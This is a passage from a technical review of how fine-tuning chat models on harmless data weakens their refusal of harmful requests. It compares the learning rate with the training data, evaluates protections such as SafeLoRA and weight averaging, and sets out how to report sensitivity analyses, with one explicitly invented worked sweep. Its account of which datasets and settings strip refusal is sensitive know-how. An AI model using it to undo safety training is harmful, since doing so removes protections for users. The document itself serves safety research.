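Refusal can also depend on how the user words the request. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. A test that uses the same format as the training data can therefore overestimate how well a model has learned to refuse.

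### Preference optimisation

Developers also teach refusal with direct preference optimisation, often after supervised training. For a harmful request $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ is a refusal and the rejected answer $y^-$ complies. The loss depends on how much the model has shifted towards the refusal since the start of training:

$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^-\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

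Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant, often around 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ has size $\beta/(1+e^{\beta m})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.05 at the start and about 0.005 once $m$ reaches 30, so the push towards refusal weakens as the model learns. But AdamW cancels the overall scale of the gradients, so the learning rate still sets the size of the steps, and a small $\beta$ doesn't by itself make them small.

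The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even if the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the harmful answer falls faster. Large steps might therefore shift probability towards text that is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, including incoherent text. This risk is inferred from the formula, and none of the experiments above tests it. Those experiments used supervised training, so the 3×10⁻⁵ that worked best for TARS doesn't indicate the right rate here. Over-refusal can probably still be reduced in a similar way, by including pairs where the request is harmless but resembles a harmful one, and a helpful answer is preferred.

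## How much is due to the learning rate and how much to the data

Kim and colleagues argue that "poor optimization choices, rather than inherent trade-offs, often cause safety problems". Fraser and colleagues conclude instead that the main cause seems to be the content or format of the training data. Taken alone, the two views would imply different results.

| | If training settings are the main cause | If data are the main cause |
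|---|---|---|
| Change the learning rate, keep the data | Harmful compliance changes a lot, and a good rate nearly prevents the damage | Harmful compliance changes little, as long as the model still learns the task |
| Change the data, keep the settings | With good settings, most harmless datasets are safe | Some datasets weaken refusal and others don't |

Both teams hold more qualified versions of these views. Some of the best evidence that the data matters comes from Kim's team. Fraser's team used a single learning rate, so they couldn't have seen the effect of changing it.

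### Different data, same settings

Cao and colleagues made the widest comparison of datasets. They trained seven chat models on five harmless datasets with three seeds, using the same LoRA recipe and 1,600 examples each time. The table shows the number of runs in which harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points.

| Training data | Runs with weakened refusal | Median rise in harmful compliance (points) |
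|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 | A few points at most |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

The learning rate was the same in every run, so it can't explain these differences. But the runs may have changed the models by different amounts. A chat model that already solves school mathematics well has less to learn from GSM8K than from the unfamiliar answers in Dolly. Cao and colleagues didn't measure how much each model learned.

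All three GSM8K runs that weakened refusal used the same model, OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. It is unclear why. Training on the same problems did little damage to the other six models, so a dataset that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Alssum and colleagues also found that GSM8K, film reviews and code all increased harmful answers from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, though the Llama model had learned to refuse from only a small set of examples. Task data are usually safer than general instructions, but they can still weaken refusal.

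Fine-tuning on general instructions can also be safe. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, on Alpaca and on Orca, a Microsoft dataset of instructions with detailed explanations. They drew two samples from Orca to match the sizes of the other two datasets.

| Training data | Examples | Harmful compliance (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96 | 3.88 |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46 | 4.98 |
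| Orca | 15,000 | 0.0 | 4.83 |
| Orca | 50,000 | 0.19 | 5.04 |

After training on 50,000 Orca examples, the model complied with one harmful instruction out of 520. The same settings weakened refusal far more with Dolly and Alpaca, so poor settings alone can't explain the damage.

Kim's team tested whether Orca was safe because it resembled data for teaching refusals. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Orca scored 0.013, Alpaca 0.005 and Dolly 0.002. Orca's top score fits that explanation, but Alpaca scored higher than Dolly and did slightly more damage. Kim's team also concede that Orca's score is too low for similarity alone to explain the result. Orca's answers came from other chat models, so they may be closer to what Llama would have written anyway. The scoring method may also have made Orca look safer, because a model trained on chatbot answers may use phrases such as "As an AI" even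 when it complies, and keyword matching counts those phrases as safe.

### Training a model on its own answers

When Fraser and colleagues replaced the original answers in Dolly and Alpaca with the model's own and kept the training settings the same, fine-tuning weakened refusal far less. This suggests that much of the damage came from the original answers rather than from the process of fine-tuning itself.

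There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a model samples an answer $y$ to a question $x$ from its own probabilities $p_\theta$. Averaged over all the answers it might give, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Individual answers still change the weights, but the changes have no direction in common. Under AdamW, the weights of a model trained on its own answers should therefore move less at the same learning rate. The lack of a common direction is exact only at the start of training and for answers sampled at temperature 1. Over several epochs the model also begins to memorise the answers it sampled, which may be why the Dolly version ended slightly less safe than it began.

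The experiment may overstate the effect of the data. If the starting model was only pre-trained, training on the original answers would also have taught it to follow instructions, and training on its own answers would have done so much less.

Training on harmless examples can still affect refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Safety Offset Learning* that safety also depends on which of the model's behaviours the examples change.

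### The data give the direction and the learning rate the size

The two views are compatible. Let $R$ be a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and let $u_t$ be the update that AdamW computes at step $t$ before multiplying it by the learning rate $\eta_t$. For small steps, the total change in refusal is about

$$\Delta R \approx \sum_t \eta_t\,(\nabla R\cdot u_t)$$

The term in brackets is negative when a step points towards less refusal. The data largely determine the step's direction, and the learning rate determines its size. A higher learning rate therefore weakens refusal more if a dataset's updates consistently weaken it, but makes no difference if the updates have no effect on refusal.

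*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* compares how the weights move during fine-tuning on everyday instructions with the direction they take when a model learns to give unsafe answers. In Qwen3-8B, training on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples moved the weights steadily in that direction. The model's safety score, where higher is safer, fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then dropped below 1 even though the weights were moving more slowly. So refusal doesn't weaken in proportion to how far the weights move, and a moderate increase in the learning rate could weaken it a little in one run and a lot in another.

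Direction and size are less separate in real training than in the formula. Changing the early learning rates sends the weights along a different path, which also changes the later gradients. This may be how ten steps of warm-up prevented most of the damage in Qi and colleagues' experiment on chat summaries, where the data were the same and the learning rates added up to almost the same total. Random movement of the weights can also weaken refusal, even if the average gradient from the data doesn't.

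### Changing both at once

A crossed experiment would train one chat model on several datasets at several learning rates, with a few seeds per combination. Four datasets, five rates and three seeds, for example, would take 60 runs. Measuring task accuracy as well as refusal would show whether a dataset looks safe at a low rate only because the model has learned little from it.

The closest published example for refusal is also in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. The paper gives every Dolly example a risk score, which depends on whether a training step on it would move the weights more towards an unsafe model than towards a safer one. Qwen3-8B then trained separately on five sets of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest, for ten epochs. At a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, Llama Guard 3 judged these shares of the answers to harmful questions to be harmful:

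| Risk score of the training examples | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest | 71.3 |
| Second highest | 29.5 |
| Middle | 10.2 |
| Second lowest | 7.3 |
| Lowest | 2.6 |

All five sets came from the same harmless dataset. Their order of risk stayed the same at every learning rate tested, but at 1×10⁻⁵ fine-tuning on the riskiest set led to only 13.9 per cent harmful answers.

At the higher learning rate, switching from the riskiest to the safest examples reduced harmful answers by 69 points. At the lower rate, the same switch could reduce them by at most 13.9 points. Lowering the rate reduced harmful answers by 57 points on the riskiest examples and could reduce them by at most 2.6 points on the safest. Neither the data nor the learning rate therefore accounts for a fixed share of the damage. A study that varies the data widely and the learning rate only slightly will find that the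 data matter more, and vice versa.

The models trained at the lower rate may simply have learned less, though, and we can't tell without a measure of task accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on several tasks, but at only two learning rates, and Joshi and colleagues gave separate refusal scores only for the settings they selected. Nobody seems to have published a full grid of settings with both accuracy and refusal for each combination.

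Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning gives a rougher check, because the method and the learning rate both changed and their effects can't be separated. On the three instruction datasets, Cao and colleagues measured harmful compliance of 34 to 59 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA and 54 to 84 per cent after full fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the ranges were 23 to 34 per cent and 41 to 71 per cent. The same data therefore led to more harmful compliance when the training setup changed.

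### Does tuning replace special protections?

Researchers have proposed many methods for preserving refusal during fine-tuning, and they usually compare them with ordinary fine-tuning. If the ordinary run used a damaging learning rate, the comparison can't show whether the method does more than a better rate would. Kim and colleagues include a tuned baseline, which makes their results on Llama-2 especially useful.

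| Method | Dolly: harmful compliance (%) | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: harmful compliance (%) | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96 | 4.46 | 18.46 | 4.98 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.81 | 4.30 | 9.81 | 4.97 |
| Tuned settings | 4.62 | 4.89 | 8.08 | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70 | 4.33 | 3.08 | 5.38 |
| A-GEM | 0.58 | 3.81 | 2.31 | 4.16 |

Mixing in safety examples looks very effective compared with the default settings, but it has no clear advantage over the tuned settings, since on Dolly those two models complied with 25 and 24 harmful instructions. A-GEM also uses safety examples, and blocks any part of a training step that would increase the loss on them. It reduced harmful compliance well below the tuned level, but its MT-Bench scores were the lowest in the table, and it scored 67.6 on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 74.8 for the tuned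 model and 80.5 for the default.

The evidence for weight averaging is stronger. On Alpaca, it cut harmful instructions answered from 42 with tuned settings to 16. On Dolly, it cut them from 24 to 14, though this is less certain because the gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The model still scored 80.0 on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so averaging doesn't seem to work by making it refuse more. Averaging also worked well for Phi, and for Qwen on plainly harmful instructions, but Qwen answered slightly more of the disguised harmful requests with averaging (70.6 per cent) than with tuned settings (66.7 per cent).

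These tests can't show whether averaging lets a model learn a new task. The original Llama-2 chat model refuses almost all harmful requests and probably converses better than any model in the table, so a method that mostly undid the fine-tuning would score well on them. Measuring accuracy on a task the original model couldn't do would answer the question.

### What the averaging formula leaves unclear

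Kim and colleagues define the average as

$$\theta_{\text{avg},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current set of weights. Here $\eta$ is the weight given to the old average, not the learning rate. They say they fixed it at 0.1, but their results for different values match the reported 2.70 per cent to $\eta = 0.25$.

Either value makes the formula hard to reconcile with the results. With $\eta = 0.25$, the original model's share of the average is $0.25^{10}$ after ten steps, or about one part in a million. The average would be almost identical to the latest weights and should offer almost no protection. Updating the average less often would keep it slightly closer to the original model, yet harmful compliance rose to 12.7 per cent when it was updated every ten steps.

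If each average became the starting point for the next training step, the method would be equivalent to lowering the learning rate. Each step would shrink to $1-\eta$ of its length, so with $\eta = 0.25$ a rate of 2×10⁻⁵ would become 1.5×10⁻⁵. A lower learning rate wouldn't explain why the frequency of averaging matters so much.

The results fit better if the method pulls the weights back towards the original model at every step, as parts of the paper's description suggest. With $\eta = 0.25$, a weight that kept moving in the same direction would settle only three full steps from its original value, so the method would strictly limit how far the weights can move. Reproducing the result would require knowing which version the experiments used.

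### SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA uses the difference in weights between a pre-trained model and its aligned version to estimate where safety lies in the weights. After ordinary LoRA training, it compares each layer's weight change with that difference. If their directions differ enough, it keeps only the part of the change that matches the difference.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA, using the most accurate checkpoint of each. The table covers the mathematics and science tasks, where models write out their working and the safety scorer is less likely to misread one-letter replies.

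| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA (%) | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 35.8 | 32.7 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 72.8 | 79.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
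| Qwen3-4B, science | 75.3 | 76.8 | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.8 | 81.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 |

SafeLoRA made all four models safer after mathematics training. After science training, it made the two smaller models safer but the two larger ones less safe, so it wasn't reliable in this test.

Oddly, the Qwen models scored 5 to 6 points higher on mathematics after SafeLoRA removed part of what they had learned from mathematics problems. This suggests that ordinary LoRA had changed the weights too much, and that the learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, used in every run, may have been too high for these models. A lower rate might have given the same gain in accuracy and perhaps in safety. A simple control would shrink the whole LoRA weight change by a constant factor until it is as small as SafeLoRA's. If the resulting model is just as safe and accurate,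 preserving SafeLoRA's chosen direction has no added benefit.

### Losses that protect particular words

Some protections change the training loss so that the model keeps its original probabilities for the words that matter most to refusal. Qi and colleagues' loss limits how much the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens change. On chat summaries, ten steps of warm-up without this loss did almost as well, though on database queries the loss also worked without warm-up.

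Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect about 50 tokens wherever they occur in an answer. They choose tokens that an aligned model gives more probability than its pre-trained version does when answering harmful questions. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's probabilities for these tokens close to their original values.

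Most of their experiments include some harmful training examples, but one set trains Qwen2.5-7B to sort news articles by topic, using only harmless data. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful answers on two tests.

| Method | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.9 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| First-token loss | 90.2 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
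| SafeLoRA | 89.2 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Protected-token loss | 88.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 7.7 points and left refusal almost unchanged, so the protections had little damage to prevent. The protected-token loss lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and the differences in safety could easily be noise. Either the learning rate (3×10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA) or the data (topic labels, which are task data) could explain why refusal changed so little.

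When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning led to harmful answers on 83.7 per cent of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 5.8 per cent with the protected-token loss. Reducing the training loss on harmful examples makes harmful answers more likely. The evidence for special protections is much stronger for this kind of data than for harmless data, although Wang and colleagues used only one learning rate and didn't test how much a lower one would help.

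### A fair comparison

Comparing protections at a single learning rate can also give a misleading ranking. *AsFT* compares its own method, which restricts the direction of weight changes, with two that alter the training data, one of which adds safety examples. The two data methods worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful answers rose quickly outside it. The paper's method worked over a wider range.

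Many comparisons still use one learning rate. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), for example, tests several protections with LoRA, all at a constant rate of 1×10⁻⁵ for 20 epochs. Using the same settings for every method favours the methods that those settings suit, so the results can show which protection did best at that rate, but not which would do best if each had a suitable rate.

Kim and colleagues defend weight averaging partly because finding good training settings takes many runs, while averaging worked at the default ones. That is a reasonable argument for a developer who can do only one run. But developers often search for a learning rate anyway to improve accuracy, and testing those models for refusal requires little extra training. Averaging also needs tuning. On Dolly, harmful compliance was 10.2 per cent with $\eta = 0.01$ and zero with $\eta = 0.4$, but the MT-Bench score fell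 to 3.29 at the higher value.

To show that a protection is necessary, researchers would need to compare it with a tuned baseline rather than an untuned one. This means giving ordinary fine-tuning as many trial runs as the protected version, choosing the best settings for each by the same rule, and comparing refusal at equal task accuracy.

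## What a sensitivity analysis should report

A sensitivity analysis repeats one fine-tuning run at several learning rates and reports how the results change. Few researchers do this. *Learning Rate Matters* reviews 64 papers on LoRA and its variants, and 46 of them present results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one considers the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many of the papers that tune a setting report only the best result, so readers can't check whether the search found the best value.

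Comparing methods at a single learning rate can make equally good methods look different. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts LoRA's matrices from the strongest components of the original weights. On mathematics problems with Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, PiSSA scored 20.7 per cent at a rate of 2×10⁻⁴ and ordinary LoRA scored 17.5. With the best rate for each, the scores were 20.7 and 20.5. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a larger gap at the very low rate of 10⁻⁶. A variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1 per cent on GSM8K and ordinary LoRA scored 52.8, mostly because ordinary LoRA learns slowly at that rate.

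Those papers compare accuracy. An analysis of refusal needs more measurements, because refusal can change while accuracy stays the same.

### The settings to state

Leaving out any of the settings below can make a result on refusal hard to interpret or compare.

| Setting | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Name, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, weight decay and numerical precision | Qi and colleagues' warm-up test used an unusual $\beta_1$ of 0.5 |
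| Peak learning rate | The value for each training method | An ordinary rate for LoRA is very high for full fine-tuning |
| Warm-up | Steps, percentage and number of examples | A percentage alone doesn't give the number of steps |
| Decay | Shape and final value | At the same peak, a constant rate nearly doubles the summed learning rate |
| Batch size and steps | Effective batch size and total updates | At a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches mean more updates |
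| LoRA | Rank, $\alpha$ and which matrices it trains | The factor $\alpha/r$ changes what a given learning rate does |

The LoRA factor is easy to overlook. It is 2 in Cao and colleagues' recipe and 1 in the *Learning Rate Matters* experiments, so a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ is not quite the same setting in the two papers.

Lee and Lee left out warm-up because a fixed percentage of training would have lasted a different number of steps at each batch size. That was reasonable for a study of accuracy, but in a study of refusal, omitting warm-up could remove an important protection. Fixing the number of warm-up steps would be better, though the number of examples they cover would still vary with batch size.

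A sensitivity analysis should also report precision, because researchers often compress models to save memory. Fraser and colleagues loaded their models with four bits per weight and used an eight-bit version of AdamW. They also cite experiments in which compression to two bits made models less safe than compression to four or eight.

Researchers should also state the test's sampling temperature, answer length limit, prompts and exact instructions to the judge, and keep them the same at every learning rate. Fraser and colleagues found temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0 in papers that introduce safety benchmarks. Cao and colleagues limited each answer to 128 new tokens, which could hide help that comes later in a long answer.

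### Choosing the grid

The grid, or set of learning rates to test, should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each rate is the same multiple of the one before. Ten linearly spaced rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ would include only one below 10⁻⁴, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. *Learning Rate Matters* uses four rates for every tenfold increase, each about 1.8 times the last. Lee and Lee use 1, 2 and 5 times each power of ten, with a few extra values, which is nearly even and easier to read.

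The grid should also be wide enough to include a rate at which the model learns too little and one at which it collapses. These are some of the accuracies of ordinary LoRA on the mathematics problems, with Gemma-3-1B and a batch size of 64:

| Peak rate | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.1×10⁻⁵ | 6.9 |
| 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 13.2 |
| 2.0×10⁻⁴ | 17.5 |
| 6.3×10⁻⁴ | 20.5 |
| 1.1×10⁻³ | 19.8 |
| 2.0×10⁻³ | 13.3 |
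| 6.3×10⁻³ | 0.0 |

A search that stopped at 2×10⁻⁴ would have missed the best rate, and its results would not have shown how close the model was to collapse. For measuring refusal, extra points are most useful at rates where accuracy has levelled off but hasn't yet fallen, because the two are most likely to diverge there. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested no rate between 2×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁴.

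The best rate also depends on the batch size. In the same experiments, it was 2×10⁻⁴ at batch size 16, 6.3×10⁻⁴ at 64 and 1.1×10⁻³ at 128. Lee and Lee found that the best rate first rose with batch size and then fell, so no simple rule predicts it. *Learning Rate Matters* recommends fixing a small or medium batch size and searching over learning rates, because a good rate gave nearly the same accuracy at all three batch sizes. Lee and Lee, who tested a much wider range of sizes, reply that a good rate can't always make up for a bad batch size. For a study of refusal, a full sweep at one batch size and a shorter one at another seems a sensible compromise.

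Computing time limits all of this. One of Lee and Lee's accuracy curves, covering nine batch sizes and three seeds, took about 1,058 GPU hours. They saved some time by trying seven learning rates with the first seed and only the four most promising with the others. A study of refusal could do the same, but it should keep every rate with acceptable accuracy, not just the few most accurate, because it may otherwise drop the lower rates at which the model still refuses.

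### What to measure at every rate

A sensitivity analysis should report at least four scores for the aligned model and for every run: task accuracy, harmful compliance, over-refusal and the share of incoherent answers. Over-refusal is included because Kim and colleagues' tuned models scored worse on harmless prompts, and coherence because Llama Guard labelled some one-letter replies unsafe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of answers to safety prompts. This takes little compute, but it can miss a short, fluent answer that has nothing to do with the question. A judge with a separate label for incoherent text, together with a person reading a sample of answers, would catch more. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the new task, such as multiple choice, because people will use the model that way. This would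 be useful to add, but it wouldn't show how the model responds to ordinary requests.

### Fixing the choice of checkpoint in advance

A run with five saved checkpoints gives researchers five chances to find a good result, so they should decide how to choose a checkpoint before they look at the scores. The simplest choice is the final checkpoint. They can also choose the one with the best validation accuracy, provided they report accuracy on questions outside the validation set.

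The rule for choosing a checkpoint can matter more than the method under test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose SafeLoRA checkpoints in two ways, by highest accuracy and by lowest harmfulness. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the most accurate checkpoint scored 67.8 per cent, with 3.2 per cent harmful answers, and the safest scored 49.7 per cent, with 2.5 per cent harmful answers. Choosing by safety alone lowered accuracy by 18 points and harmful answers by 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be noise.

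When researchers pick the most accurate of many checkpoints, its score also exaggerates how good it is. If 20 checkpoints are equally accurate and each score has an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the highest score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Real checkpoints share test questions and much of their training, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, though still present. Similarly, picking the checkpoint with the lowest harmful compliance makes it look safer than it is, so researchers need one set of harmful prompts for choosing the checkpoint and another for reporting its results.

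### Why one seed is not enough

In Cao and colleagues' LoRA experiments, three seeds of the same recipe differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by up to 26. These are four of their results, in per cent:

| Model and training | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Code-Alpaca, LoRA | 13.2 | 35.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca, LoRA | 59.0 | 34.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly, full fine-tuning | 68.8 | 53.5 | 84.4 |
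| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, LoRA | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The aligned Qwen3-14B complied with 1.4 per cent of harmful requests. A researcher who ran only seed 2 would report a rise in compliance of 9 points, and one who ran only seed 1 would report a rise of 34. Full fine-tuning of Llama on Dolly varied even more between seeds, by 31 points.

The median of 5 points includes the mathematics and medical datasets, which mostly left refusal unchanged. On the three instruction datasets, the median difference among LoRA seeds was about 7 points. Noise therefore tends to be larger where refusal has weakened, so researchers can't assume that noise measured at a low learning rate applies at a high one. Accuracy also gets noisier near collapse. In one set of runs in *Learning Rate Matters* with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, the standard deviation of accuracy across three runs was 0.6 points at the best rate and 10.0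 points at the next rate up.

A difference of 7 points among three seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4.5. If two learning rates have that much noise and $n$ seeds each, the gap between their means must exceed about

$$t\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

to stand out at the usual 95 per cent level. Here $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ is 2.78 for three seeds per rate and 2.23 for six. The gap must be about 10 points with three seeds and 6 points with six. Three seeds can therefore detect the large effects in this field, but not modest ones. Claims that a safeguard would survive later training have also failed when other researchers changed the seeds or the schedule.

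### Sampling error

A test with a limited number of prompts adds its own uncertainty. If a model gives 20 harmful answers to 200 prompts, the measured rate is 10 per cent, but another 200 prompts of the same kind would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval estimates the range of plausible true rates:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

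Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of prompts and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With $\hat p = 0.1$ and $n = 200$, the numerator is $0.1096 \pm 0.0427$ and the denominator is 1.0192, so the interval runs from about 6.6 to 14.9 per cent.

This formula also works near zero, where many aligned models score. If none of 200 answers is harmful, it gives an interval from 0 to 1.9 per cent, while the simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of zero width. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many prompts.

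A comparison between two models can be more precise when both answer the same prompts. Suppose one model complies with 20 of 200 requests, the other complies with 36, and both comply with 12 of the same requests. The difference then depends only on the 8 requests that just the first model complies with and the 24 that just the second does. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.4 if the tests are treated as unrelated. Researchers need to have saved the result for every prompt to calculate this, and readers can check it only if those results are public.

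Neither calculation includes variation between seeds. Testing three seeds on the same 200 prompts also doesn't give 600 independent prompts. A report should give the interval for each run and the spread across seeds separately.

### Summary measures and their limits

A sweep produces a table of numbers, and a few summaries make it easier to compare with others. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, define learning-rate sensitivity as

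$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\in[a,b]}\left[\min\bigl(\ell(\eta),\,\ell_0\bigr)-\ell^*\right]$$

where $\ell(\eta)$ is the final validation loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss in the sweep and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training. This is the average amount by which a run falls short of the best one. The limit $\ell_0$ prevents a single failed run from dominating the average. They trained language models from scratch and usually averaged over seven rates from 3×10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻¹. A version for accuracy in fine-tuning could be

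$$S_A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(A^*-\max(A(\eta_k),\,A_0)\bigr)$$

with $K$ rates, best mean accuracy $A^*$ and aligned accuracy $A_0$.

Wortsman and colleagues list three limits of a single sensitivity value. Two values aren't comparable if the learning rate means something different in each experiment, as it does for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The value also depends on the range of rates tested, which should shift with the best rate. And the sensitivity is zero if every run is equally bad. They recommend always showing the full learning-rate curve as well. They also found that a longer warm-up lowered the sensitivity, so the value depends on the training recipe as well as the model.

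The same average would be misleading for harmful compliance, because an undertrained or collapsed model can have the lowest compliance. The analysis should first find the rates that give acceptable accuracy. This usable range contains every tested rate whose mean accuracy is within a set tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best, and its width is the highest such rate divided by the lowest. In the Gemma experiments at batch size 64, the rates that reached about 90 per cent of the best accuracy covered a factor of 3.2 for ordinary LoRA and 5.6 for PiSSA. The width is only as precise as the grid, since the real edges lie between tested rates. *AsFT* similarly compares the range of rates over which protections keep harmful answers low.

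Within the usable range, the spread of harmful compliance is the highest mean minus the lowest:

$$\max_{\eta\,:\,A(\eta)\,\ge\,A^*-\varepsilon} H(\eta)\;-\min_{\eta\,:\,A(\eta)\,\ge\,A^*-\varepsilon} H(\eta)$$

Among learning rates with similar accuracy, the gap between the highest and lowest mean compliance comes closest to measuring how much refusal can change when accuracy doesn't, but noise inflates it. If five rates had the same true compliance and each was run with three seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, the gap would still average about 6 points.

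The accuracy-compliance frontier keeps more detail. A learning rate is on the frontier if no other rate does at least as well on both accuracy and harmful compliance and better on one. The frontier shows how much extra harmful compliance comes with each gain in accuracy. But it ignores over-refusal, so a rate that produces a model that refuses nearly everything could still be on it.

### A worked sweep

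All the numbers in this example are invented. A chat model starts with 50 per cent task accuracy, 4 per cent harmful compliance and 6 per cent over-refusal. Researchers fine-tune it with LoRA at five peak rates, each about 3.2 times the previous one, with three seeds per rate. They use 200 harmful prompts and beforehand set the accuracy tolerance at 2 points. The last two columns give means.

| Peak rate | Accuracy by seed | Mean accuracy | Compliance by seed | Mean compliance | Over-refusal | Incoherent answers |
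|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 57, 58, 59 | 58.0 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 70, 71, 72 | 71.0 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2.0×10⁻⁴ | 71, 72, 73 | 72.0 | 9, 16, 26 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| 6.3×10⁻⁴ | 71.5, 72.5, 73.5 | 72.5 | 27, 31, 38 | 32 | 5 | 1 |
| 2.0×10⁻³ | 12, 35, 61 | 36.0 | 6, 15, 21 | 14 | 2 | 46 |

The most accurate learning rate is 6.3×10⁻⁴, but at that rate the model complies with 32 per cent of harmful requests. If the researchers had instead required at most 10 per cent harmful compliance, 10 per cent over-refusal and 2 per cent incoherent answers, the most accurate rate meeting those limits would have been 6.3×10⁻⁵. At that rate, mean accuracy is 1.5 points lower and harmful compliance is 25 points lower.

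The gap in compliance between these two rates is about seven times its standard error, and their accuracies are within the tolerance, so they show a divergence. The evidence about the middle rate is weaker, because its three seeds range from 9 to 26 per cent and it isn't clearly different from either neighbour. A researcher who ran only the first seed would have seen 9 per cent and chosen the middle rate under the same limit, although its average is 17 per cent.

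At the highest learning rate, compliance seems to fall back to 14 per cent, but this is because almost half the model's answers are incoherent, not because it has started refusing again.

The usable range runs from 6.3×10⁻⁵ to 6.3×10⁻⁴, a factor of ten, and compliance within it spreads over 25 points. The accuracy sensitivity is

$$S_A = \frac{14.5+1.5+0.5+0+22.5}{5} = 7.8$$

points. Most of that comes from the two extreme rates, which few developers would use, so this number alone would say little about the choice they face. The frontier is more useful here. It contains every rate except the highest. Moving from the lowest rate to the second gains 13 points of accuracy for 2 points of compliance. The next two moves gain 1.5 points of accuracy between them and add 25 points of compliance.

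Even the safer choice needs another test, because a developer releases one model, not the average of three. If that model gives 14 harmful answers to 200 prompts, its Wilson interval runs from 4.2 to 11.4 per cent, so its true rate could still be above the limit. With 28 harmful answers to 400 new prompts, the interval would run from 4.9 to 9.9 per cent, and its upper end would be just below the limit.

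### A short checklist

1. State the optimiser and its constants, the peak rate, the warm-up in steps and as a percentage, the decay and final value, the batch size, the total steps and the precision. For LoRA, add the rank, $\alpha$ and the trained matrices.
2. Space the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, and include one that underfits and one that collapses.
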